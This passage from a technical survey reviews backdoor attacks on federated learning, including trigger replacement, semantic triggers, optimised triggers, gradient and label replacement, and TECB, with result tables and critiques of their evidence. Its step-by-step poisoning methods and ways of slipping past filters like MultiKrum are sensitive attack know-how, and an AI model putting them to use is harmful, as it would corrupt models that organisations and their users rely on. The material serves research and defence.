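In *Backdoor Attack Against Split Neural Network-Based Vertical Federated Learning*, He, Shen and colleagues (2023) replace the attacker's whole embedding with a trigger vector, an attack that later papers call BASL or BackSplitVFL. During training, the attacker does this to a very small number of target-class samples without changing their labels. At inference, it does the same to any sample it wants misclassified. He, Shen and colleagues report an ASR of up to 94% across four datasets with two parties.

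In BASL, described by Liu and colleagues, the attacker builds the vector by collecting similar embeddings from the target class and finding their density centre with the mean-shift algorithm. The algorithm starts at one point and repeatedly moves to the average of the nearby embeddings until it settles where they are most crowded. This centre is less sensitive than an ordinary average to a few unusual or mislabelled samples. The attacker then multiplies the centre by a scaling factor to increase its influence on the top model.

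An additive trigger leaves evidence for the true class in the attacker's embedding, so it must overcome that evidence as well as the other party's. Replacing the embedding removes the attacker's share, so the trigger only has to overcome the other party's evidence. If the top model is linear, multiplying the new embedding by $k$ multiplies its contribution to each class score by $k$, so a large enough $k$ can outweigh the other party's contribution.

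Zhao and colleagues tested both attacks in the same set-up. The floor is again the ASR of a trigger with no effect.

| Dataset | Parties | Floor | VILLAIN | BASL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 10.0% | 9.99% | 88.04% |
| Satellite | 16 | 25.0% | 15.10% | 100.00% |
| KUHAR | 2 | 5.6% | 0.04% | 72.11% |
| PTB-XL | 3 | 20.0% | 26.34% | 98.84% |
| Vehicle | 2 | 33.3% | 40.87% | 87.61% |
| NUS-WIDE | 5 | 50.0% | 55.27% | 82.04% |

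BASL performs far better on every dataset, though it starts with several labelled target-class samples, while VILLAIN needs one. On Satellite, BASL lowered the main-task score, which weights all classes equally, from 66.76% to 57.24%. When Zhao and colleagues implanted a separate backdoor for each Satellite class, BASL worked only for the largest class. Liu and colleagues found that BASL was almost as ineffective as VILLAIN when there were four passive parties.

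BASL's trigger is an enlarged version of a typical target-class embedding. Liu and colleagues' own attack sends a similar vector and often succeeds without any poisoning, so a high ASR for BASL does not show how much the poisoning contributed. Here too, only a test on an unpoisoned model could separate the effect of the poisoning from that of the trigger itself.

BASL and VILLAIN both include limits meant to make their embeddings look normal, but Zhao and colleagues found these limits too loose. BASL keeps its trigger within the largest values seen in clean embeddings, but a vector near that maximum is unusual, and a threshold that passes 99% of clean embeddings would easily catch it. VILLAIN scales its additions to the normal variation of each element, but they could still move an embedding outside the usual distribution.

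### Natural-looking triggers in horizontal learning

A horizontal client has to use an input trigger, and most studies use an artificial one, such as a coloured square in a corner. In *Beyond Corner Patches*, Herath and colleagues test semantic triggers, which are objects that could appear naturally in the scene. Their attack, SABLE, uses sunglasses to make a hair-colour classifier predict "black", and a small blue cap above a stop sign to make a traffic-sign classifier classify the sign as a priority sign. An image-editing model adds the object to real photographs from an instruction such as "add black sunglasses to this person".

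This is dirty-label poisoning by two of eight clients. In the hair-colour task, which uses CelebA (photographs of celebrities), each client has 1,000 images and each malicious client puts sunglasses on 300. It keeps the original of each edited image too, and trains on both with the loss

$$L = L_{\text{CE}} + \lambda_{\text{sep}}\big[c-\lVert\phi(x)-\phi(x')\rVert_2^2\big]_+ + \lambda_{\text{reg}}L_{\text{reg}}.$$

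The term $L_{\text{CE}}$ trains the network to classify clean images correctly and to assign edited ones to the target class. In the middle term, $\phi(x)$ and $\phi(x')$ are the network's internal vectors for the original and edited versions of an image. The brackets turn negative values into zero, so the term pushes the two vectors apart until their squared distance reaches $c$. The last term penalises parameters that move far from the server's current model, which makes the update look more like one from an honest client.

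The baseline in the table uses the same sunglasses and caps but neither of the extra terms. MultiKrum is a defence in which the server keeps only the updates that are closest to the others. The attack success rate (ASR) is measured on a separate set of triggered test images.

| Task and network | Baseline, plain averaging | SABLE, plain averaging | Baseline, MultiKrum | SABLE, MultiKrum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
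| Hair colour, ResNet-18 | 77.20% | 81.30% | 52.10% | 84.50% |
| Hair colour, VGG-16 | 91.60% | 91.70% | 79.10% | 94.50% |
| Traffic signs, VGG-16 | 96.60% | 100.00% | 63.40% | 98.40% |

Natural-looking triggers can work even with ordinary poisoning. The extra terms make a large difference only when the server filters updates, and even then not always. Under another defence, FLAME, the ResNet-18 hair-colour results were almost equal, at 59.30% and 59.80%. Herath and colleagues conclude that tests with corner patches substantially underestimate the threat. But their experiments include no corner patch, so they do not show whether natural triggers are more effective or harder to filter than corner patches.

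A natural trigger also has drawbacks for the attacker. People wearing sunglasses could set off the backdoor by accident, and honest clients may have correctly labelled photographs of such people, which would weaken the backdoor. The attacker cannot adjust the object by gradient descent, as it could the pixels of a patch, and has to choose from a set of plausible edits instead.

An attacker can choose the trigger's colour. Herath, Zhao and Bagchi (2026), in *Color Matters*, compared black and white versions of masks and sunglasses on the same hair-colour task. Two of ten clients were malicious, and each put the trigger on 300 of its 1,000 images, so 6% of all training images carried it. The researchers ran the attack from black hair to blond and from blond to black. For each direction, they made every version from the same pool of photographs, so that little besides the accessory and its colour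 changed. If one colour were simply easier for the network to detect, it should work better in both directions.

| Trigger | Attack direction | Black, no defence | White, no defence | Black, SABLE with MultiKrum | White, SABLE with MultiKrum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask | Black to blond | 84.70% | 91.70% | 71.80% | 86.10% |
| Mask | Blond to black | 99.90% | 91.30% | 99.80% | 95.50% |
| Sunglasses | Black to blond | 87.90% | 94.10% | 90.10% | 96.90% |
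| Sunglasses | Blond to black | 96.60% | 93.00% | 97.70% | 94.90% |

The colour closer to the target hair colour had the higher ASR in all eight comparisons. Without a defence, the gap ranged from 3.6 to 8.6 points. The largest gap, 14.3 points for masks under MultiKrum, is the least certain because the black mask's result had a standard deviation of 35.49 points.

The pattern is consistent, but its cause is unclear. The model may learn the link more easily during training when the colours match. Alternatively, even a model with no backdoor may treat a face with a white mask as slightly more similar to the faces of blond people. Herath and colleagues did not test this second explanation. The study covers only two colours and one dataset.

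Even so, these results make studies that test only one version of a trigger harder to interpret. An ASR of 85% or 92% could reflect how well the trigger suits the target class as well as the strength of the attack. Similarly, a defence tested only against black masks with the target class "blond" could look more effective than it would against white masks.

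## Optimising a trigger without access to the server's model

A fixed trigger has little effect on a network until training links it to the target class. An attacker can instead optimise the trigger so that it already pushes predictions towards that class. *Silent Killer* (Lederer, Maimon and Rokach, 2023) tested this in ordinary training on pooled data, poisoning 1% of CIFAR-10 without changing any labels. It compared a plain colourful square with a square of the same size with optimised pixels. Averaged over three networks, optimisation raised ASR on triggered test images from one chosen source class by 45.76 points.

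Optimising a trigger requires the gradient of the loss with respect to the trigger. A client in horizontal federated learning has the whole model, so it can compute this gradient, but averaging then changes the model the trigger was fitted to. A passive party has neither the loss nor the top model.

### Carrying the gradient back to the trigger

The passive party can still compute the gradient, because the active party returns the part it is missing, $\partial \ell_i/\partial e_i$ for each sample $i$. An honest party uses this and the chain rule to compute the gradient with respect to its bottom model's parameters, but an attacker can also compute the gradient with respect to the input.

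Suppose the attacker adds a trigger $\delta$ to its features $x_i$ and sends the embedding $e_i = f_a(x_i+\delta)$, where $f_a$ is its bottom model. It knows $f_a$, so it can compute how the embedding changes with the trigger. Averaging over $m$ samples gives

$$\nabla_\delta \ell = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{\partial \ell_i}{\partial e_i}\,\frac{\partial e_i}{\partial \delta}.$$

One update step is then

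$$\delta \leftarrow \text{clip}_{[-\epsilon,\,\epsilon]}\big(\delta + \alpha\,\text{sign}(\nabla_\delta \ell)\big).$$

The attacker moves each element of the trigger by $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss, then clips it to between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$. For example, suppose the active party returns the gradient (0.3, −0.1) for a two-element embedding, and a small increase in the "income" feature raises the embedding's elements at rates of 2 and 1. The gradient for income is 0.3 × 2 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.5, which is positive, so the attacker raises the income element of the trigger by $\alpha$.

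The active party always computes the loss from the true label, so the attacker can use the gradients only to push a prediction towards or away from the true class, not towards a class of its choice. To get these gradients, the attacker must submit triggered samples during training. The active party updates the top model on the same samples, so improving the trigger this way also poisons the model.

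### The universal adversarial backdoor attack

Chen, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Adversarial Backdoor Attacks to Fool Vertical Federated Learning in Cloud-Edge Collaboration*, build an attack on this update for tasks with two classes, 0 and 1. It is universal in the sense that the attacker adds the same trigger to every sample. They write it as a two-level problem:

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\ell\big(F_{\Theta(\delta)}(x_i+\delta),\,1-\tau\big) \quad\text{where}\quad \Theta(\delta)\in\arg\min_\Theta \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell\big(F_\Theta(x_i+\delta),\,y_i\big).$$

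Here $F_\Theta$ is the complete model, with the parameters of all parties, and the trigger goes only into the attacker's features. The upper level chooses the trigger that causes the largest loss on $M$ samples from the non-target class, $1-\tau$. The lower level is the parties' joint training on all $N$ samples, which now carry the trigger but keep their correct labels. Neither level has a simple solution while the other is changing, so the attack alternates between them in every batch:

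1. The attacker adds the current trigger to all its samples and sends their embeddings.
2. The active party computes the loss from the true labels, updates the top model and returns the gradients.
3. The attacker picks $m$ samples that probably belong to the non-target class and uses their gradients to update the trigger.
4. The parties update their bottom models.

The attacker triggers every sample in only one of 100 passes through the data. Chen and colleagues explain that doing so for longer could damage main-task accuracy, and that the lower level resembles adversarial training, which teaches a model to resist such perturbations.

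The size limit $\epsilon$ probably has no effect in Chen and colleagues' experiments. They set it to 10, but on the LendingClub dataset the step size is 0.08 and one pass takes about 85 batches, so no element of the trigger can move by more than about 6.8. On the Zhongyuan dataset, the maximum is 7.2. They argue that the trigger does not need to look natural because nobody else sees the attacker's features.

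#### Why two classes make labels unnecessary

With two classes, raising the loss on non-target samples is enough to steer them to the target class, because a sample pushed away from its true class can only move towards the other one. With ten classes, the same step could push a sample towards any of the other nine. For such tasks, the related attack TECB adds gradient replacement, in which the attacker reuses a gradient recorded for a target-class sample.

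The attacker still has to find non-target samples, and it does so from the lengths of the gradients. In a two-class model that gives class 1 a probability $p$, the gradient for a sample with label $y$ is

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial e} = (p-y)\,\frac{\partial z}{\partial e},$$

where $z$ is the model's score before it becomes a probability. If class 1 is rare, $p$ is usually small. In LendingClub, about 7% of loans are in class 1. A model that gave every loan a probability of 0.07 would produce a factor of 0.07 for class 0 and −0.93 for class 1, so the rare class would have gradients about 13 times as long. The attacker sorts each batch by gradient length, and treats the longest as class 1 and the shortest as class 0.

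The attacker needs no labelled samples but must know that there are two classes and which one is rare. Zhao and colleagues doubt that a passive party would even know the number of classes.

The test set-up also made the attack easier. The top model was a single linear layer with one output, so $\partial z/\partial e$ was the same for every sample in a batch. All the returned gradients therefore lay along one line, with those for class 0 and class 1 pointing in opposite directions. The attacker could have separated the classes exactly by direction, without comparing lengths. Any one of these gradients would also have revealed the top model's weights on the attacker's embedding, except for their scale and sign. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about top models with hidden layers.

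#### Results on loan data

Chen and colleagues tested the attack with two parties that each held about half the features. They used the LendingClub dataset, which has 107,864 loans, and 10,000 loans from the Zhongyuan dataset. About 17% of the Zhongyuan loans were in class 1. Class 1 marks borrowers who defaulted, so an attacker who wants bad loans approved would choose class 0 as the target.

ASR in the table counts only inputs from non-target classes. The third column shows how often an unattacked model misclassifies such inputs as the target class when they carry no trigger. The fourth column gives results for a baseline that violates the protocol by changing the labels of 1% of training samples and adding a random-noise trigger to them.

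| Dataset | Target class | Clean model, no trigger | Baseline with changed labels | Universal adversarial backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LendingClub | 0 (repaid) | 32.15% | 85.90% | 99.49% |
| LendingClub | 1 (defaulted) | 0.04% | 99.35% | 99.25% |
| Zhongyuan | 0 (repaid) | 66.38% | 96.34% | 100.00% |
| Zhongyuan | 1 (defaulted) | 6.45% | 96.94% | 89.69% |

The most impressive result is on LendingClub with class 1 as the target, where ASR rose from almost nothing to 99.25%. The 100% on Zhongyuan is less impressive because the clean model already classified two thirds of defaulters as reliable. The 89.69% is uncertain because its standard deviation over five runs was 14.91 points. The attack did not measurably harm the main task. AUC, the chance that the model scores a random defaulter as riskier than a random reliable borrower, changed by at most 0.04 points.

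When the target was class 0, one sample per batch was enough to guide the trigger on Zhongyuan, and ten were enough on LendingClub. Class 1 needed about 50 per batch. Timing mattered mainly for class 1 on LendingClub, where ASR fell from nearly 100% to about 80% if the attack came at the end of training. Chen and colleagues suggest that this happens because gradients shrink as the model converges. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the update uses only the sign of the gradient and so moves the trigger equally far however small the gradient is.

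### BadVFL: moving triggered embeddings towards the target class

The BadVFL attack by Naseri and colleagues, which is different from Xuan and colleagues' attack of the same name, works with more than two classes. The attacker shapes the trigger without using the loss, by trying to make triggered samples from a source class produce embeddings like those of the target class. It can check this similarity with its own bottom model.

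The attacker begins with auxiliary data, such as 40 labelled images for CIFAR-10. It trains a small classifier on their embeddings and uses the classifier to guess the labels of the training samples. It then chooses a source and a target class, either at random or by finding the two classes whose embeddings are closest on average.

The attacker next decides where to place the trigger, a small square, in each image. It computes a saliency map, which shows how strongly each pixel affects the loss of the attacker's own classifier. It then slides a 3×3 or 5×5 window over the map and puts the trigger where the average gradient is largest, so the position differs between images.

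The attacker then works towards the objective

$$\min_{f_a}\ \sum_i \big\lVert f_a(x_i^s+\delta)-f_a(x_i^t)\big\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert\delta\rVert_2\le\epsilon,$$

where $x_i^s$ is a source-class sample and $x_i^t$ a target-class sample. The limit on $\delta$ keeps the trigger small. As written, the formula adjusts only the bottom model, but Naseri and colleagues also describe learning perturbations for some of the training samples. During training, the attacker replaces a share of its target-class samples with the poisoned versions.

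For example, the active party might receive an embedding that resembles a triggered aeroplane for a sample correctly labelled "automobile". If this happens often enough, the top model learns to classify that region of the embedding space as "automobile". At inference, the embedding of a triggered aeroplane falls into the same region, so the model classifies it as "automobile" too. Because the two classes now overlap, the model also makes more mistakes on ordinary images.

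#### Results on CIFAR-10

Naseri and colleagues split each image between two parties and trained for 100 rounds. Without an attack, main-task accuracy was 81%. By default, the attacker used a 5×5 trigger to make the model classify aeroplanes as automobiles, started poisoning at round 60, and poisoned 10% of the target class (500 images, or 1% of the training set). The attack success rate (ASR) apparently counts only triggered test images from the source class. Each row below changes one setting.

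| Change from the default | ASR | Main-task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 77% |
| Closest pair of classes (dog to cat) | 89% | 76% |
| 3×3 trigger | 79% | 80% |
| Random trigger position | 62% | 78% |
| Poison 1% of the target class | 61% | 81% |
| Poison 50% of the target class | 93% | 70% |
| Start poisoning at round 30 | 73% | 79% |
| Start poisoning at round 90 | 37% | 81% |
| Auxiliary labels for only 4 of the 10 classes | 84% | 76% |

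Choosing the closest classes helped more when the attacker poisoned only 5% of the target class. ASR was then 84%, compared with 72% for the random pair, and main-task accuracy did not fall. However, classifiers often confuse dogs with cats without any trigger. Naseri and colleagues do not report how often that happened, so some of the gain may be ordinary misclassification.

An attacker that starts poisoning too early has to rely on poor guesses about the labels, but waiting too long leaves too few rounds for poisoning. Naseri and colleagues conclude that label inference needs to be about 60% accurate. Yet when the attacker had auxiliary labels for only four classes, inference was 34% accurate overall and the attack worked almost as well. The attacker only has to recognise the source and target classes, so overall accuracy is a poor guide to whether its inferred labels are good enough.

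Zhao and colleagues measured a much lower ASR of 15.49% for this attack on CIFAR-10, but they averaged over all ten true classes. If the trigger moved 85% of aeroplanes to the target class, left 80% of automobiles correctly classified and had no effect on other classes, the average ASR would be 16.5%. The two results may therefore be compatible.

Their result on the two-class dataset NUS-WIDE is harder to reconcile with the original. With two classes there is only one possible source class, so averaging could not hide a successful attack. ASR was 49.86%, the rate expected from a trigger with no effect. Naseri and colleagues had reported 79% on Criteo, a two-class advertising dataset, with a trigger that set half of the numerical features to a value outside their normal range.

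### Silent Poisoning

*Silent Poisoning* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) develops both approaches in one framework. Its input-space attack uses the gradients exchanged during training to make subtle changes to the attacker's features, so that the model learns a different relationship between inputs and labels. Like the universal adversarial backdoor, this attack needs no surrogate for the missing part of the network. Its latent-space attack steers embeddings towards those of the target class, which resembles BadVFL and LR-BA. According to *Vertical Federated Learning for Effectiveness, Security, Applicability* (2024), LR-BA fine-tunes the attacker's bottom model to produce chosen embeddings.

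Li and colleagues' main addition is a penalty for changes that would be easy to detect, along with a measure of how statistically consistent the poisoned data are. They use this measure to trade attack success against detectability, and report high success rates with attacks that remain difficult to detect. This trade-off would address a weakness that Zhao and colleagues found in earlier attacks. In their tests, more effective attacks were easier to identify with a simple check on the size of embeddings.

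### Testing the trigger on a clean model

Like BASL's enlarged embeddings, an optimised trigger may succeed without a backdoor. Even an honestly trained network will misclassify inputs with small, carefully chosen changes (adversarial perturbations), and a single perturbation can work on many inputs. The active party could not stop such an attack by removing poisoned training samples.

The control is again to test the same trigger on a model trained the same way but without poisoning. The difference in ASR between the two models is an estimate of how much the poisoning contributed, but it may be too high, because a trigger fitted to one network can work less well on another. A stricter test would also optimise a new trigger against the clean model, with the same size limit and number of steps.

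*Poisoning-based Backdoor Attacks for Arbitrary Target Label with Positive Triggers* (2024) reports the basic control for centralised training on CIFAR-10. The attacker optimised its trigger on a separate clean network and poisoned 1% of the data, changing the labels of those samples.

| Trigger | ASR on a clean model | ASR on a poisoned model |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed patch | 0.52% | 99.87% |
| Optimised perturbation | 74.82% | 99.91% |

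Poisoning accounts for almost all of the fixed patch's success but only about 25 points of the optimised trigger's, even though the two perform equally well on the poisoned model. As a similar control, Lederer and colleagues plotted their optimised trigger's success without poisoning alongside their main results.

In vertical learning, attacks can succeed without poisoning, either by amplifying embeddings, as Liu and colleagues did, or by optimising inputs. In *ADI*, Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2022) attacked honestly trained models at inference by optimising one party's input. On MNIST, they could alter about a third of the attacker's inputs so that the model gave the attacker's chosen answer for more than 95% of the other party's inputs. Their attacker could observe the model's predictions, which passive parties cannot always do.

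Neither Chen and colleagues nor Naseri and colleagues report a control that applies the trigger to a clean model. Chen and colleagues give their clean model inputs without the trigger, so its results show the ordinary error rate, not the trigger's effect alone. They also include two attacks that act only at inference. One reverses the sign of the attacker's embedding and multiplies it by 20. With class 1 as the target on Zhongyuan, it reached an attack success rate (ASR) of 95.19% on a clean model, compared with 89.69% for their own attack.

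The other inference-time attack optimises a perturbation for each input. On LendingClub, its success rate was 87.35% with class 1 (defaulters) as the target, but only 1.65% with class 0 (reliable borrowers). The second figure is probably not a fair test, because Chen and colleagues seem to have run one attack towards class 1 and scored it against both targets. The model classified 1.65% of defaulters as reliable under target 0 and 98.35% of them as defaulters under target 1. These figures add up to exactly 100%, as do those for reliable borrowers, which is what would happen if both sets of scores came from the same run.

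There is another reason to doubt that the universal adversarial backdoor implants much of a backdoor. During the attack, every training sample carries the trigger, whatever its class, and every label is correct. The trigger therefore does not help predict the label, and it is not obvious why the model would learn to link it to the target class. Chen and colleagues cite changes in main-task performance as evidence that the attack injected a backdoor, but these changes are smaller than the variation between runs. The trigger may well work mainly as an adversarial perturbation.

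The evidence for a real backdoor is stronger for BadVFL. ASR fell from 85% to 37% when poisoning began at round 90 instead of round 60, even though the attacker had more time to infer the labels. If the trigger worked well on a clean model, shortening the poisoning period should not have lowered ASR so much. This suggests that poisoning contributed a large part of the 85%, though only a test without poisoning could show how much.

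## Gradient replacement and trigger mismatch

Trigger mismatch is a difference between the conditions under which a trigger is trained and those under which it is used at inference. In vertical learning, it comes mainly from clean-label poisoning, where the trigger appears only on target-class samples, and from later changes to the network. Gradient replacement is meant to avoid this mismatch by training the attacker's bottom model on triggered samples from other classes.

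### How mismatch arises

Clean-label poisoning gives the top model little reason to learn the trigger. Suppose the target class is "truck", the top model is a single linear layer, and the attacker adds its trigger to trucks. One training step then changes the weights for "truck" by

$$\Delta W_\tau = \eta\,(1-S_\tau)\,e,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $e$ is the joined embedding, including the trigger's effect, and $S_\tau$ is the probability that the model already gives to "truck". If the model recognises the truck from its ordinary features and gives it a probability of 0.98, the factor $1-S_\tau$ is only 0.02. If the attacker hides its share of those features and the probability drops to 0.30, the factor is 0.70, which makes the step 35 times as large.

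At inference, the trigger appears on an image of a frog and has to outweigh the features that indicate "frog", which it never had to do in training. This would explain why Xuan and colleagues doubled their attack success rate on CIFAR-10 by replacing the attacker's features in target-class samples before adding the trigger.

Changes to the bottom model also cause mismatch, because they alter how far the same trigger shifts the embedding. Suppose a bottom model multiplies income by a weight of 2, and the trigger adds 3 to income. The trigger shifts the embedding by 6, and the top model learns to respond to a shift of that size. If later training lowers the weight to 0.5, the same trigger shifts the embedding by only 1.5. A similar problem arises when the attacker is still optimising the trigger, because the top model learned an earlier version than the one the attacker finally uses.

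Triggers added directly to the embedding avoid part of this problem because they do not pass through the bottom model. However, the top model and the embedding that receives the trigger can still change. Experiments rarely isolate these effects, so the evidence for them is weaker than for the mismatch caused by clean-label poisoning.

### How gradient replacement works

Liu, Yi and Chen designed gradient replacement for a passive party that knows one sample of the target class. The attacker puts its trigger on samples of any class and trains its bottom model as if they belonged to the target class:

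1. When the known sample comes up in a batch, the attacker records the gradient that the active party returns for its embedding, $g_{\text{rec}}$.
2. When a triggered sample $i$ comes up, the active party returns a gradient based on that sample's true label. The attacker discards it.
3. The attacker updates its bottom model on the triggered sample with the recorded gradient instead, multiplied by an amplification ratio $\gamma$:

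$$\theta_a \leftarrow \theta_a - \eta\,\gamma\, g_{\text{rec}}\,\frac{\partial e_i}{\partial \theta_a}.$$

The recorded gradient shows how to change an embedding to make the model more confident in the target class, so applying it to triggered samples should move their embeddings towards that class.

The amplification ratio matters because the recorded gradient reflects the model's error on the known sample, not on the triggered one. Suppose there are three classes, the active party adds up the parties' outputs, and the target is class 2. If the model gives the known sample probabilities of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, the recorded gradient is (0.1, −0.2, 0.1). A triggered sample from class 1 might have probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, so the gradient needed to move it to class 2 is (0.9, −0.95, 0.05). The recorded gradient points in roughly the same direction but is less than a fifth as long.

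A larger $\gamma$ compensates for this and for the small number of triggered samples. But it cannot help once the model classifies the known sample almost perfectly, because the recorded gradient is then close to zero. The attacker also cannot tell from the recorded gradient when the model already classifies the triggered sample as the target class.

Gradient replacement is most useful when trainable layers hide the labels. Without such layers, the attacker can read the true label from the returned gradient and compute the correct gradient for the target class.

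### Why a trainable top model can undo the attack

A trainable top model can learn to classify the altered embeddings correctly. For example, suppose the attacker wants triggered sevens to be classified as zeros, and its bottom model begins to give them embeddings like those of zeros. The active party receives these embeddings with the correct label, "seven", and trains the top model to classify them as sevens, which undoes the effect of the bottom model's change.

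This cannot happen in the same way when the active party only sums the parties' outputs, because the sum has no parameters to adjust. The other passive party's bottom model could adapt, but its inputs do not contain the trigger, and it would have to compensate for each triggered sample separately.

Liu, Yi and Chen hide the altered embeddings during training. For each triggered sample, the attacker sends a random vector to the active party but still updates its own bottom model with the recorded gradient. The top model is therefore never trained on the altered embedding paired with the true label. At inference, the attacker sends the triggered sample's real embedding, which should now resemble one from the target class.

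This prevents the top model from learning to reverse the attack, but also from learning the trigger. The attack works only if the bottom model's output falls in a region that the top model already assigns to the target class. The recorded gradient gives a direction in which to move the output, but not the location of that region. With a hidden layer, the best direction can also differ between the known sample and the triggered one.

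### Results on MNIST and NUS-WIDE

Liu, Yi and Chen tested the attack with two passive parties and an active party that held only labels. On MNIST, each passive party held half of every image, and the attacker's trigger was four white pixels near the bottom right corner. It appeared on 600 of the 60,000 training images.

On NUS-WIDE, a dataset of tagged photographs, the other party held image features and the attacker held 1,000 text features. The trigger was a naturally occurring value, the last text feature being equal to 1. Only 152 of the 60,000 training samples had it, and 125 of these were labelled "animal". The attacker wanted the model to classify such samples as "buildings", although only three of the 152 belonged to that class.

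When the active party had no trainable layers, both the backdoor and the main task reached high accuracy over a reasonable range of amplification ratios. Liu, Yi and Chen chose a ratio of 10 for their other tests. They then gave the active party a 32-node trainable layer and had the attacker send random vectors. The attack failed on MNIST but succeeded on NUS-WIDE.

Liu, Yi and Chen do not explain the difference between the NUS-WIDE and MNIST results. One possibility is that most triggered NUS-WIDE samples were animals, so the bottom model mainly had to learn to move one class towards another, whereas on MNIST it had to move digits from all ten classes. The attacker's text features may also have mattered more to the NUS-WIDE predictions than half an image did to the MNIST predictions. The results are hard to compare with those of other studies because the paper does not make clear whether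 backdoor accuracy was measured on triggered training samples, test samples or both.

The trainable layer also raised main-task accuracy from 95.7% to 97.1% on MNIST and from 88.5% to 88.7% on NUS-WIDE, so an active party would have good reason to use one even if it were not worried about attacks.

### Label replacement under encryption

Some vertical protocols encrypt the embeddings and the gradients for individual samples, so a passive party sees only an average over the batch. *Batch Label Inference and Replacement Attacks in Black-Boxed Vertical Federated Learning*, by Liu, Zou and colleagues, shows that this does not prevent gradient replacement, because the attacker can copy or alter an encrypted gradient without decrypting it.

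If the attacker has inferred a sample's label, it can turn the encrypted gradient into one for the target class. The encryption allows addition, so the attacker adds 1 to the entry for the true class and subtracts 1 from the entry for the target class. For example, a gradient of (0.2, −0.5, 0.3) for a sample of class 2 becomes (0.2, 0.5, −0.7), which is the gradient the active party would have returned if the label were class 3.

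The other version needs no label inference but requires at least one known target-class sample. The attacker swaps the samples' positions in the protocol:

1. It pairs a triggered sample with a known sample of the target class.
2. It sends the triggered sample's embedding in the known sample's place.
3. The active party computes a gradient from the known sample's label, which is the target class. The attacker amplifies this gradient and uses it to update its bottom model on the triggered sample.
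4. The attacker can send a random vector in the triggered sample's own place, so that the top model does not learn its true label.

This improves on reusing an old gradient because the returned gradient now depends on the triggered embedding, so it shrinks when the attack is working and grows when it is not. If the top model is trainable, it also trains on the triggered embedding paired with the target label and can learn to associate the two.

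However, the swap removes the mismatch only in the attacker's features, because the other party still supplies the known sample's features. During training, the top model might receive the attacker's half of a triggered frog image with the other party's half of a real truck image. At inference, both halves come from the frog image.

Liu, Zou and colleagues tested label replacement on MNIST, NUS-WIDE and two CIFAR datasets, using ten known target-class samples. In some settings, the model assigned more than 90% of triggered samples to the target class instead of their original class. If the amplification ratio was too high, the backdoor worked but the main task failed. The CIFAR results are imprecise because only 20 test images carried the trigger, so each image accounted for five percentage points of the success rate. The paper's protocol also sums the parties' outputs without a trainable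 top model, which avoids the problem that made the earlier attack on MNIST fail.

Whether this counts as clean-label poisoning depends partly on the definition. Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Backdoor Defense via Label Consistency in Vertical Federated Learning*, class it as dirty-label because swapping the embeddings has much the same effect as changing a label. However, the active party's labels remain correct.

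### Conflicting results from later tests

Xuan and colleagues compared gradient replacement with their own BadVFL attack in two-party tests with a linear top model.

| Dataset | Main-task accuracy, no attack | Main-task accuracy, gradient replacement | Main-task accuracy, BadVFL | ASR, gradient replacement | ASR, BadVFL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 80.96% | 77.08% | 80.69% | 44.07% | 94.98% |
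| ImageNet | 79.63% | 73.01% | 79.47% | 19.21% | 93.15% |
| BHI | 91.90% | 88.45% | 89.52% | 98.93% | 99.11% |
| IMDB | 85.62% | 81.99% | 85.01% | 51.98% | 98.97% |

Gradient replacement did well only on BHI. On IMDB, which has two classes, a trigger with no effect could have done about as well if every test input counted. Gradient replacement also lowered main-task accuracy on all four datasets, which Xuan and colleagues attribute to the random vectors.

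They blame the low ASR on the attack's strong dependence on the known sample, and also say that the attack neglects the other party's features. The dependence is plausible. If the known sample is easy to classify, its gradient soon becomes too small to change the model much. If it is unusual, its gradient may mostly reflect whichever class the model confuses it with. An average ASR of 44% could therefore combine near-complete successes with near-complete failures.

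Chen, Xiang and colleagues obtained much higher figures for label replacement. They needed strong attacks to test a defence, so they tuned both label replacement and VILLAIN for the best attack performance. Label replacement poisoned 1% of the training data and VILLAIN 5%. The table shows results with two parties and no defence.

| Dataset | ASR, label replacement | ASR, VILLAIN | Main-task accuracy, label replacement | Main-task accuracy, VILLAIN |
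|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.10% | 99.82% | 73.50% | 82.50% |
| NUS-WIDE | 95.88% | 99.99% | 87.10% | 85.82% |
| CINIC-10 | 88.20% | 99.93% | 61.12% | 75.16% |
| ImageNette | 93.85% | 99.98% | 59.69% | 73.24% |

They do not specify which test inputs ASR counts, but at rates this high the choice would make little difference on the ten-class datasets.

The two studies may not contradict each other. Xuan and colleagues cite the original attack, which reuses a recorded gradient and never passes the triggered embedding to the top model, whereas label replacement passes it along with the target label. Tuning could also explain much of the gap, and neither study tests the two versions side by side.

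Both studies suggest that label replacement lowers main-task accuracy. On the three image datasets, accuracy was 9 to 14 points lower than under VILLAIN. The survey *Vertical Federated Learning* (2022) says label replacement keeps main-task accuracy high, but these results make that hard to accept as a general claim. An active party that knew roughly what accuracy to expect could well notice a loss of this size.

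### TECB: training the trigger before replacing gradients

*A Practical Clean-Label Backdoor Attack with Limited Information in Vertical Federated Learning* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2023) presents the target-efficient clean backdoor (TECB), a two-phase attack that combines an optimised trigger with gradient replacement. It is designed for an attacker that knows only a few target-class samples and does not try to infer the labels of the rest.

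In clean backdoor poisoning, the attacker trains a trigger and poisons the model during normal training. The active party computes the loss on known target-class samples from the target label, so the attacker can reverse the sign of the update used in the universal adversarial backdoor attack and lower this loss at each step. This trains the trigger towards the target class even when there are many classes.

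In target gradient alignment, the attacker then fine-tunes the poisoned model to make the backdoor more effective in complex tasks with many classes. According to Liu and colleagues, this step uses gradient replacement to deal with differences between the training and inference triggers.

The two phases seem to complement each other. The first trains the top model on samples that pair the trigger with the target label, which the original gradient replacement attack never does. But those samples also contain genuine target-class features. The second phase replaces gradients on triggered samples from other classes, which would train the bottom model to produce target-like embeddings for them too. It also comes later in training, so the bottom model has less time to change afterwards.

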